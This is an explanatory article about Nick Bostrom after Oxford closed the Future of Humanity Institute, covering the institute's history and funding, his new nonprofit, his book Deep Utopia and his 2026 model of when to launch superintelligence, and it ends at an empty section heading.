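# Nick Bostrom after the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

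## The Future of Humanity Institute, its closure by Oxford, and Bostrom's new organisation

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who studies humanity's long-term prospects and the consequences of advanced artificial intelligence. He studied philosophy, physics, logic and computational neuroscience, and had joined the University of Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow by 2003. From 2005 he directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people, was a bestseller. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024, and Bostrom has since left the university for a small nonprofit, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. He now writes more about how AI could benefit people, which some readers have taken as a sign that he has changed his mind about the danger.

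Several terms recur in Bostrom's work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, so a permanent global tyranny could count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Bostrom calls the wider subject macrostrategy, the study of how present choices affect humanity's long-term outcomes. On his personal website, he compares people to ants that carry needles all day with little idea why they do it or whether it is good that they do. He worries that someone who has missed one crucial consideration may work hard at making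 things worse.

### Nineteen years at Oxford

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who wrote about the future, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it funded Bostrom's institute, FHI. The journalist Tom Ough (2025) recounts this history in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, drawing on interviews with Bostrom and many former staff. FHI's grant covered a few people for three years. Bostrom hired three researchers, including Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who stayed until the institute closed and wrote its official history. Nobody had to teach, and the pressure to publish in the usual journals eased over the years.

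The institute's early work was mostly about the ethics of human enhancement, partly because a European Union grant paid for it. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that the researchers felt bound to write papers other academics would recognise, and that they sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. They produced 40 journal papers and five books in the first twenty months or so. By about 2010 they had decided that enhancement mattered less over the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI, and most of them dropped it. Sandberg describes this as the institute's usual method. Its researchers would pick a neglected question, show that someone could make progress on it, attract others to it and then move on.

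AI came to dominate FHI's work by accident. Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. After periods at FHI, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to shape its behaviour. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe set up a programme on AI governance (how governments and companies should manage the technology), which grew into FHI's largest team.

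Much of the remaining output concerned how to reason with little evidence. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that if a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the report contains an error is far larger, so the figure offers little reassurance. They applied the point to fears that particle accelerators might destroy the planet, and found the existing risk analysis somewhat flawed. Bostrom, Sandberg and Milan Ćirković described an "anthropic shadow" in the historical record, which makes catastrophes that would have wiped out the observers look rarer than they are, because nobody would have survived to record them. The "unilateralist's curse", from a paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas, arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action alone. Whoever is most optimistic about the action takes it, so it happens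 too often.

In the closing statement on its website, the Future of Humanity Institute claimed to have helped start the fields of AI alignment and AI governance, as well as effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. The claim to a partial role is fair, since Sandberg grants that FHI was often one of several early actors and that outside associates did much of the field-building. Ough guesses that AI governance would have emerged without FHI, but later and with fewer trained people.

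Sandberg also gives the sums that paid for all this.

| Funder | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | £1.3m | 2006–2012 |
| Oxford Martin School, future technology programme | £1.2m | 2012–2014 |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9m | 2013–2016 |
| Private individuals | £0.76m | before 2016 |
| Future of Life Institute, first grant round | $1.8m | 2015 |
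| European Research Council | €2m | mid-2010s |
| Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | 2017 |
| Open Philanthropy | £13.3m | 2018 |

Elon Musk paid for most of the 2015 grant round of the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. Ough calls his donation the first major funding for technical work on AI safety, and newspapers later used it to label Bostrom Musk's philosopher. His donation was small compared with the grants from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Martin's school, Amlin and the private donors gave a total of roughly £4.2m over FHI's first decade, while Open Philanthropy's two grants came to £14.9m. The second grant was the largest donation the philosophy faculty had ever received. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute*, part of it would launch a two-year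 programme for early-career researchers and pay for up to eight graduate students.

FHI was at its largest just before the pandemic. Sandberg puts the peak at around 40 staff and Bostrom at about 50 people. Their figures may differ because Sandberg counts interns and visitors separately.

### From the freeze to the closure

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and from raising money. (Ough dates the hiring freeze to late in the year and attributes it to the university; Sandberg and the closing statement attribute it to the faculty.) The faculty occasionally lifted the hiring freeze after negotiation, but never permanently. FHI was unusually vulnerable to a freeze because of how Bostrom hired. Oxford makes it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so he had hired people on contracts of two or three years and renewed only about 30 per cent of them. This let him take chances on unusual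 candidates, but it also meant that FHI would empty within a few years if it couldn't recruit. By June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. Much of the £13.3m remained unspent.

The governance team left in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. FHI's leaders asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which was badly received. They considered handing management to a chief executive while Bostrom kept charge of research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty, and leaving the university altogether, but none of these plans went ahead. Staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, and they suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the move to physics, though Ough cites no document that shows whether it did.

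On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had written in 1996, aged 23, with an apology, after learning that Émile P. Torres, a longtermist turned critic, had found it. He had sent it to the Extropians, an online mailing list of enthusiasts for transcending human biology. In it he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear the claim. In his apology he repudiated the email and called unequal access to education, nutrition and healthcare deeply unfair. He also wrote that whether genes contribute to group differences in cognitive ability was outside his expertise. Some colleagues disapproved of the apology, and one FHI alumnus called it insensitive. Oxford suspended Bostrom and barred him from contact with his staff while the university and the faculty investigated. In August 2023 a university representative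 told him that they did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to his post.

Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who asked for his computer back. Bostrom was in the Alps, working on a book. He told Ough that the end came as a relief, because he had expected the faculty to let the institute "bleed out". He left Oxford and said later that year that he was in no hurry to return to university life.

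### Why Oxford closed it

Oxford said in a brief statement that it regularly reviews how it organises research, and that after such a review "the decision was made to close the Future of Humanity Institute". It added that FHI had made an important contribution and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work. Ough sent the university detailed questions and received the same statement. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment. Bostrom reports that the university told him it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him. No published account cites a fuller explanation from the faculty, so nearly all the detail comes from people who worked at FHI.

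Bostrom blames the local administration, and on his website he writes of "bureaucratic strangulation". In an earlier magazine version of the chapter, Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, quotes him as wishing he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were arriving to "throw sand into the gears". (The magazine receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's biggest donor, and says so.)

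There is good evidence of friction between FHI and the university. One administrator counted 308 emails to get a single small grant paid into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Jan Kulveit, who ran a Covid-19 forecasting project at FHI, was offered philanthropic money to extend it to the whole world before the second wave. He could not use the money, partly because it would have paid outside software engineers and the university would have found such a grant too hard to process.

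Every former staff member Ough spoke to believed that the freezes were meant to stifle FHI, but they were inferring the motive. A small office overwhelmed by a fast-growing institute would have caused many of the same delays.

Sandberg concedes much more than Bostrom does, which makes his report more credible. He writes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics to keep a stable relationship with its faculty, and that it several times made serious missteps because it misjudged how other parts of the university would receive a message. He also thinks it "somewhat failed" to replace its informal early structure with something suited to forty people. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, was blunter, writing on an effective altruism forum that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences were petty. Staff used Gmail where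 the university wanted Outlook, and travelled without filing risk assessments. Someone forgot to cancel a SIM card bought for a visitor, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the programme for early-career researchers, put the criticism directly to Bostrom in his resignation letter of August 2021. The letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who had put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. Somebody passed it to the faculty, to the dismay of FHI's staff. Bostrom regards the letter as well-meaning and says it set the institute back administratively by about a year. In 2019, staff had already listed threats to FHI's survival in a shared document, and many of them had named administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze.

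Oxford's references to bandwidth and the staff's references to strangulation may describe much the same problem. FHI had become larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its people were not philosophers. Sandberg himself attributes the unspent millions partly to the faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring. Niel Bowerman, assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". If that is right, the faculty was handling the paperwork of an institute whose output it did not much value, and it had little reason to take on more.

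Other critics object to FHI's ideas. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, thinks much of its research was poor and perhaps harmful. She objects that FHI treated dangers such as AI and pandemics separately, when it should have focused on the institutions and incentives that produce them all. She and Ough discuss the example of factory farming, which breeds new diseases and which a researcher thinking only about better masks would miss. People at FHI usually answered that a small institution could expect few quick results from working on such underlying causes. Cremer also criticises Bostrom's leadership as autocratic and unresponsive to warnings. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute considers FHI's picture of a single runaway AI outdated, though he accepts that it may still prove right and credits Bostrom with serious research. Torres and others read the email and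 the apology as evidence that eugenics lies behind longtermism.

Someone might want FHI closed for these reasons, but none of the critics shows that the faculty acted on them. The faculty's other choices suggest it did not object to the subject itself. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional group that also worked on longtermism, outlived FHI in the same faculty. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new AI laboratory there, with different staff and a promise of "big-picture thinking" about AI.

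The email was probably not the main cause, because the freeze began more than two years before it surfaced. Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the email had played no part in the decision. It may still have hurt FHI slightly. For much of 2023 FHI had no director to argue for it, and the university refused to discuss the institute's future with anyone else. FHI's reputation had already suffered in late 2022 from the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto business, because he had been planning large gifts to longtermist causes.

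At the pub gathering that staff call FHI's wake, Toby Ord said its death had been "over-determined". That seems about right, though some causes probably mattered more than others. The institute's size and its neglect of its host would have got it into trouble even without a scandal, and the freeze then did most of the damage. Only the faculty's own records could show whether someone there also wanted it closed.

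### The Macrostrategy Research Initiative

Bostrom's new organisation predates the closure. Companies House's *MACROSTRATEGY RESEARCH INITIATIVE LIMITED* lists a single officer, Tobias Newberry, appointed director on 7 August 2023, and no resignations. A British company must have a director from the day it is formed, so this one must have been formed then. A forum comment, *Nick Bostrom's website now lists him as "Principal Researcher, Macrostrategy Research Initiative"*, also gives August 2023 and adds that Newberry had spent a few years at FHI and the Global Priorities Institute. Oxford cleared Bostrom that same month, before the faculty's decision on contracts. The date suggests that people close to Bostrom were preparing a way out while FHI still existed, which would fit the talk of leaving the university, but the register doesn't record why the company was formed.

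Bostrom is not legally a director of the company. He calls himself its founder and principal researcher on his website, while an undated press biography, *Media resources and contact information*, gives his title as "Director of Research". Beyond the purpose indicated by its name, little about the organisation is public. Bostrom's website lists no research programme for it and no colleagues apart from an executive assistant. He writes there that he now thinks mostly about AGI and superintelligence, after recent work on the moral status of digital minds and the subject of his 2024 book, *Deep Utopia*.

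The initiative's known funding is modest. It comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an occasional visitor to FHI's old offices, through a grant process in which outside evaluators recommend sums. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $154,000 for the initiative's general support, payable through another nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $60,000, payable to the company itself. In each round the initiative had already won an advance grant larger than the final recommendation, $170,000 in 2024 and $80,000 in 2025. The fund counts the excess as additional money distributed, so the initiative probably received the larger sums. Tallinn's support over the two years therefore comes to about a quarter of a million dollars, enough for a few salaries at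 most. Bostrom told Ough in 2024 that short projects suited the present moment better than books, which take years to write.

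## Deep Utopia, the 2024 book on life in a solved world

Bostrom spent about six years on *Deep Utopia*, the last book he finished at Oxford. It was published on 27 March 2024, about three weeks before FHI closed, according to Smith's *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*. *Superintelligence* had dealt with what might happen if AI went wrong. In the new book, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and use it well. Machines would then do everything better than people can, and he asks what would be left to give a human life value. He calls this future a solved world because technology and good governance have removed humanity's practical problems. Life there would be post-instrumental, meaning that nobody would need to do anything as a means to something else.

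Bostrom hadn't planned to write a whole book about life in a solved world. In Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia*, he tells the interviewer Rhett Morgan that public discussion of future technology seemed "stuck at a very superficial level", with people going straight from unemployment and retraining to a verdict that AI was good or bad. He also thought that thinking about a solved world could teach people about the values they already have. He compares such a world to a particle accelerator, which uses extreme conditions to break things into their parts. Someone who runs every morning may do it for health, pleasure and company, and in ordinary life those reasons are mixed together. Imagining a world where health takes no effort helps show whether running has value in itself.

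He gave another reason to the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*. If things go well, some group, perhaps in an AI company or a government, will have to decide what sort of future people want. The book's "secret purpose" is to give that group something to read first. Bostrom suspects the answer could depend on the attitude people bring to it, and he hopes they will be generous, open-minded and playful.

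The book's form is playful. An older, crankier Bostrom lectures from Monday to Saturday in a hall that keeps changing its corporate sponsor. Three friends gatecrash the lectures and argue about them afterwards at the public baths. Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, explains that the text also includes the lecturer's handouts and the stories he sets as homework. In one story, a fox and a pig try to end suffering in their forest and fail. In another, the world's richest man leaves his fortune to a space heater. The trustees cannot work out what would benefit a heater, so they add an AI to it, and it gradually becomes superintelligent. A character then asks whether the trustees should have stopped if the heater had wanted to stay a heater. The book won a PenCraft award for fiction in the intrigue category.

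### Losing work, then losing the point of effort

Bostrom first has to explain why abundance has not already ended work. Around 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that a century of growth would make people four to eight times richer, and that they would then hardly need to work. The growth came, but Bostrom estimates that working time has fallen by only about a quarter. "Greed has triumphed over sloth", he told Greenberg. People spent most of the gain, much of it on positional goods, which people value for being better than what others have. If two billionaires each want the longest yacht in the world, no amount of growth can satisfy both. People who already have enough food and shelter can therefore keep working indefinitely to get ahead of each other.

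For the same reason, Bostrom thinks paid work would end because nobody had any use for human labour, rather than because people had all they wanted. The owner of the second-longest yacht might still want a longer one, but could not earn the money if machines did every job better and for less than the cost of feeding a worker. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as jobs where customers insist on a conscious human being, but otherwise expects nearly full unemployment. People would live on income from capital and land. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) notes that he leaves open what would happen before then, since automating most jobs but not all of them could raise or lower wages.

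Bostrom calls this loss of paid work shallow redundancy and considers it a "relatively superficial" problem. Children and retired people do not work, and nobody regards them as failures. A society without jobs would need a culture of leisure, with schools that put less weight on being useful and more on enjoying and appreciating things. Hammerton finds this part of the book persuasive, partly because Bostrom gives historical precedents. Agatonović (2025) is less ready to treat the loss as minor, because people have traditionally realised themselves through work.

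People also have practical reasons for their leisure activities, and deep redundancy begins when those reasons disappear. People exercise to get fit, but in a solved world tiny robots could condition the body overnight. They study to learn, but an AI could write the knowledge into their brains. In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis describes how Bostrom examines shopping, exercise, learning and parenting, and finds in each a large practical component that people tend to overlook. He compares these practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape, and wonders what shape human lives would have without them.

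The last step in the argument is that people could also redesign their own minds. Bostrom calls a world with this power "plastic". Contentment would be easy there, since anyone who felt useless could edit the feeling out. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, concludes that the worst outcome on Bostrom's assumptions is safe and permanent bliss. The remaining worry is that people would mistakenly feel that their lives were rich and meaningful.

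To make sense of that worry, Bostrom distinguishes pleasure, interestingness, purpose and meaning, which people usually conflate. Pleasure is how good an experience feels. Interestingness belongs to the activity or the life itself, regardless of how anyone feels about it. In an example he borrows from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a man called Peer rewires his brain to delight in carving chair legs and makes hundreds of thousands of them. Peer's life is boring even though he never feels bored. Purpose requires a worthwhile goal that takes sustained effort and draws on a person's abilities. A nurse on a miserable night shift has plenty of purpose but very little pleasure. Meaning concerns a life as a whole, and Bostrom ties it to a purpose large enough to absorb much of that life and reach beyond its everyday concerns.

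Interest is the value most likely to run out over a very long life. Bostrom thinks a reader might exhaust Shakespeare after a few decades of study. But he points out that novelty declines early in any life, and suggests that none of his lectures can be as interesting as a first toy xylophone is to a child. Adults find other compensations, such as a cup of tea, which gives only a little value but may give as much the hundred-thousandth time as the first. He compares a life with no growth left in it to a kaleidoscope, whose patterns change endlessly under fixed rules.

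### The five defences

Bostrom offers what he calls "five rings of defence" against emptiness, according to Cuthbertson's interview for *The Independent*, *AI and the meaning of life*. He builds them from an empty slate and leaves aside the end of disease and other suffering, though he thinks that might be reason enough to want a solved world.

Bostrom starts with pleasure, which philosophers tend to sneer at. He admits that it is intellectually dull but says it might be the most important single item. People who look down on it, he argues, have never experienced the pleasure that mature technology could provide.

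He then adds the texture of experience, his term for the content that comes with the pleasure. A person might delight in a beautiful landscape or in understanding quantum physics, perhaps with an enhanced mind that could take in more of either. In some traditional ideas of heaven, the blessed likewise feel joy from contemplating God.

Bostrom's next defence moves beyond contemplation to activity done for its own sake, which can be worth doing even when a machine could supply the result. Activities usually need goals, and people can invent them. Bostrom calls an invented goal an artificial purpose and gives golf as an example. Nobody needs a ball to be in a hole, and anyone could carry it there by hand, but the golfer adopts the goal of getting it there using only a club. People in a solved world could likewise rule out help from machines.

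Golf may still seem a poor substitute for work that somebody needs, so the last defence rests on purposes that a person does not invent. Suppose Anna wants Ben's wishes to come true, and Ben wishes for Anna herself to do something. Anna then has a real reason to do it, and no machine can do it for her. Bostrom admits to Greenberg that this case is "a little bit hokey", but thinks subtler versions are everywhere. A family tradition, for example, lapses if robots perform it. Greenberg adds the example of a wedding speech, which disappoints the couple if the speaker had an AI write it. Bostrom expects such reasons to matter more once the urgent ones have gone. He calls them quiet values and compares them to stars, which are hidden by sunlight during the day.

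Whether any of this adds up to a meaningful life depends on the theory of meaning. Bostrom discusses the theory of the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, on which a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value. By that standard people in a solved world fall short, because their efforts produce nothing that machines would not have produced anyway. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating the good shouldn't be enough, and develops a theory of his own on which it can be. Hammerton's assessment seems right: Bostrom shows that at least one plausible theory permits highly meaningful lives in utopia, without showing that it beats its rivals. (Metz calls the book "brilliant" in an endorsement that Bostrom prints on its web page.)

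### Raising a child in a solved world

Child-rearing is a good test of the scheme because many people would say it is the last thing a machine could make pointless. Bostrom writes that a superintelligent AI could build a perfect substitute for a parent, so parents would be "slightly harming" their child whenever they did the job themselves. The table applies his distinctions to the usual reasons for doing it.

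| Reason for raising a child oneself | What becomes of it |
|---|---|
| The child needs care and teaching | It goes, because a machine provides both better |
| The parent enjoys it | The enjoyment survives, but the parent could have it without a child |
| It is moving to watch this person grow up | It survives, though watching does not require doing the work |
| It is a hard project that stretches the parent | Other projects could replace it |
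| The child wants this parent | It survives for as long as the child wants it |
| The family's traditions call for it | It survives where the tradition requires the parents in person |

Artificial purpose works much less well for parenting than for exercise. A runner who refuses the overnight robots is the only one who loses by it, but when a parent refuses the better nanny, the child loses something too, which is hard to justify as a game.

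The case for parents therefore rests mostly on the child's wishes and on tradition, and both could weaken. Bostrom wonders whether a generation that grows up with AI companions will see the preference for human company as a hang-up of older people. Even if children still want their parents, child-rearing would fill only a small part of a life that lasted thousands of years.

### What reviewers made of it

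Reviewers disagreed most about the style. Hammerton mostly enjoyed the playfulness but understood why others might find the book bloated and want it cut to a third of its length. The reviewer at steve.blog (2024) complained of "countless digressions" and advised skipping the sections about animals. Bayesian Investor recommended reading only the Tuesday and Wednesday chapters.

Alexander liked the book but criticised its defences in the most detail. He found the arrangement between Anna and Ben gimmicky, at least in its bare form, and doubted that sport would survive. Weightlifting is exciting because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict every lift from a competitor's genes and routine, there would be little left to contest, and if people could redesign their bodies, it would be hard even to define an unfair advantage. These problems seem to damage competitions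 more than solitary challenges, since a climber may not care that the result was predictable. Religious ritual has a similar problem, because a superintelligence might establish which religion, if any, is true.

Alexander also regrets that none of the book's many stories is set in utopia, where readers could judge whether the lives looked worth living. Bostrom told Kirkus Reviews that the three friends, who spend their days at lectures, parties and hot springs, are "a fragment of utopia", which partly answers this complaint. But they still live in a world with fire alarms and officious deans, so their story hardly tests the book's harder claims.

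Several reviewers object that Bostrom assumes away the difficult part. Bayesian Investor finds little reassurance that people can reach such a utopia safely. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* on Overcoming Bias, thinks it quite unlikely that creatures like us would long stay rich, at peace and in control of machines far more capable than we are. Smith objects that people in utopia will not all be equal. Bostrom told Greenberg that the book deliberately "brackets" alignment, governance and the ethics of digital minds. He agrees that most effort should go into reaching utopia at all, but thinks somebody should ask what comes next.

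That is a good answer about how to reach a solved world, but it does less to meet the objection about power, because power would still matter once we got there. Bostrom mentions zones where people could give up the protection of machines and face real danger, and Alexander asks whether a dying climber who changes his mind should get help. Someone would have to make that rule. The book also says that a growing population could drive wealth per person back down to ordinary levels, though Bayesian Investor complains that it offers too little analysis to tell whether there is a good solution. Preventing this would presumably take either lasting cooperation or an authority able to limit births, so a solved world needs politics of some kind, which Bostrom barely discusses.

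Hanson also complains that the book reflects the values of Bostrom's own milieu, with little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants. Davis asks why it considers only humans, when a plastic world would mostly contain other kinds of mind. Davis overlooks the space heater, and Bostrom told Greenberg that he wants the future to go well for animals and digital minds too. But the main argument does concern people with recognisably present-day wants, which they might not keep if they could edit them.

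The lectures end without an answer because a dean cuts off the fictional Bostrom as he is about to reveal the meaning of life. Hammerton wanted a proper conclusion, and in particular an account of how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure, without which nobody can tell whether the exchange is a good one. Bostrom says that he never meant to argue for a thesis and designed the book as an experience to help readers think for themselves. But he also hopes people will read it before choosing a future, and they would have to weigh meaning against pleasure without his help.

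## The 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence

*Deep Utopia* assumed that people had safely reached a solved world. Early in 2026, Bostrom considered how much risk people should accept to get there, and how soon they should try. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) concludes that people alive today would often gain from an early launch, even one with a high risk of killing them all.

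The working paper responds to calls to stop developing advanced AI, such as the global ban that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of those now alive will die within decades. He thinks building superintelligence is more like bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, to which other writers have compared it. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the small daily risk of death accumulates, and success would bring many more years in better health. It may be worth waiting for a better surgeon, but not for too long.

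Bostrom argues from a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might exist in future, so it treats extinction as the loss of all later generations as well as the rest of existing people's lives. Bostrom's earlier papers, such as "Astronomical Waste" (2003), mostly took the impersonal view, on which even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. He had planned to cover that view in this paper too, but put it off to future work that, he admits, "might never get done". The person-affecting case for speed was not new to him, since *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, already includes it.

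He also limits himself to "mundane" considerations, meaning those most educated people would not find outlandish. He leaves out "arcane" ones, such as aliens, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He thinks these matter but would obscure the simpler points.

### The 97 per cent threshold

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. Bostrom supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average.

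If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, life expectancy after launching is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The threshold is so high because the paper assumes superintelligence would add so many years to the average life. If it added only 20, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised to find that even a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors should be willing to take bigger risks.

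### How long to wait

In practice people could also launch later. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that both happen at a steady rate, and derives the wait that gives the highest life expectancy:

t* = (1/r) ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

- t* is the best wait, in years.
- p0 is the catastrophe probability for a launch today, meaning the chance that it kills everyone.
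- m0 is the annual death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 0.025.
- m1 is the annual death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If it removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g), where ln is the natural logarithm.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once.

If the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety work cuts it by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105, the expression in brackets is about 2.68, and its logarithm is about 0.99. Dividing by r gives a wait of 9.4 years, which matches the paper's table. By then the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Another year of safety work would cut it by roughly two percentage points, but 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and most of them would have survived a launch. After that, waiting does more harm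 than good.

The same equations give a life expectancy of about 700 years for an immediate launch and 910 for a launch after 9.4 years. Waiting 30 years would cut the risk to 2 per cent, but life expectancy would be only about 670 years because more than half of today's people would have died before the launch. Someone who counts only existing people should therefore prefer launching now, at a 50 per cent risk, to waiting 30 years.

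A higher starting risk lengthens the wait but does not change the risk at launch. From 99 per cent, people should wait 15.9 years and then accept the same 19 per cent. The speed of safety work has a less obvious effect. If it halves the risk every year, the best wait from 50 per cent is 3.9 years, because the job is soon done. If it removes only 1 per cent a year, it is best to launch immediately, because waiting achieves too little. Long waits make sense only when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. (The table has one misprint, which a reader found by rerunning the model. For a starting risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the wait should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

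### Changing the assumptions

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The table shows their effects for a starting risk of 50 per cent, and each row keeps the assumptions of the row above.

| Assumption added | Wait if risk falls 10% a year | Risk at launch | Wait if risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: life-years only | 9.4 years | 19% | None |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% | 29.1 years |
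| Life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% | None |
| Moderate risk aversion | 8.4 years | 21% | 4.4 years |

Discounting favours a later launch because it shrinks the value of distant centuries, while death in the near future remains almost as bad as before. A better quality of life after the launch favours an earlier one, but only up to a point. Even if life afterwards were ten times as good, people facing the 10 per cent case should still wait 4.1 years to improve their chance of reaching it. When the gap in quality is large enough, discounting instead favours an earlier launch, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

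Bostrom accounts for risk aversion because most people value an extra decade more in a short life than in a very long one. Few would stake their lives on a coin flip to double the years they have left. He uses a typical estimate of risk aversion from health economics, which is fairly mild. Someone that risk-averse would still accept a 50 per cent chance of immediate death for a future about two and a half times as valuable.

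Bostrom says that these "robustness checks" don't overturn the basic result. The result holds up well when safety work is fast, but when it is slow, the best wait varies from none to 29 years. Nobody knows how fast the risk would fall, so the tables are little help in choosing an actual date. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

He also considers giving extra weight to the worst-off, which philosophers call prioritarianism. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many would not live to see a safer one, so favouring them brings the best date forward, though he doesn't calculate by how much. Whether the date moves earlier or later depends on who counts as worst-off. On what he calls the "full cup" view, a person who has reached about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years. The young would then have the stronger claim,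 and the best date would be much later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

### A short pause once AGI exists

In the models so far, someone could launch AGI today and safety work proceeds at a constant pace. Bostrom then divides the wait into the time until AGI exists and a deliberate pause before its general release. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of the pause, when researchers can test the real system and use its abilities in their work. He expects progress to slow after that as they run out of easier problems.

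In one of his eight scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5 per cent of the risk each year until it arrives. The risk then falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for about three and a half months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. The best pause is 9.4 months if the risk today is 20 per cent, 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent and five years if it is 95 per cent. In the 50 per cent case, the risk has fallen to about 39 per cent when AGI arrives, and the pause cuts it to about 20 per cent. That pause ends when progress slows to 5 per cent a year, which is too slow to justify more deaths and delay.

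If people could also speed up the arrival of AGI, the best plan would be to get it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan would bring the launch forward by five years compared with waiting for AGI and then pausing, but raise the risk from 20 to about 26 per cent.

Bostrom's advice depends heavily on a windfall of safety knowledge from testing the finished system, which he assumes rather than estimates. His reasons for expecting it are plausible, but the case for building the system quickly weakens if testing teaches researchers much less than he supposes. In a further model, the launch date depends on the results of safety tests. In the five-year scenario, with the starting risk unknown, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent.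 He notes that this works only if those in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

### How a pause could backfire

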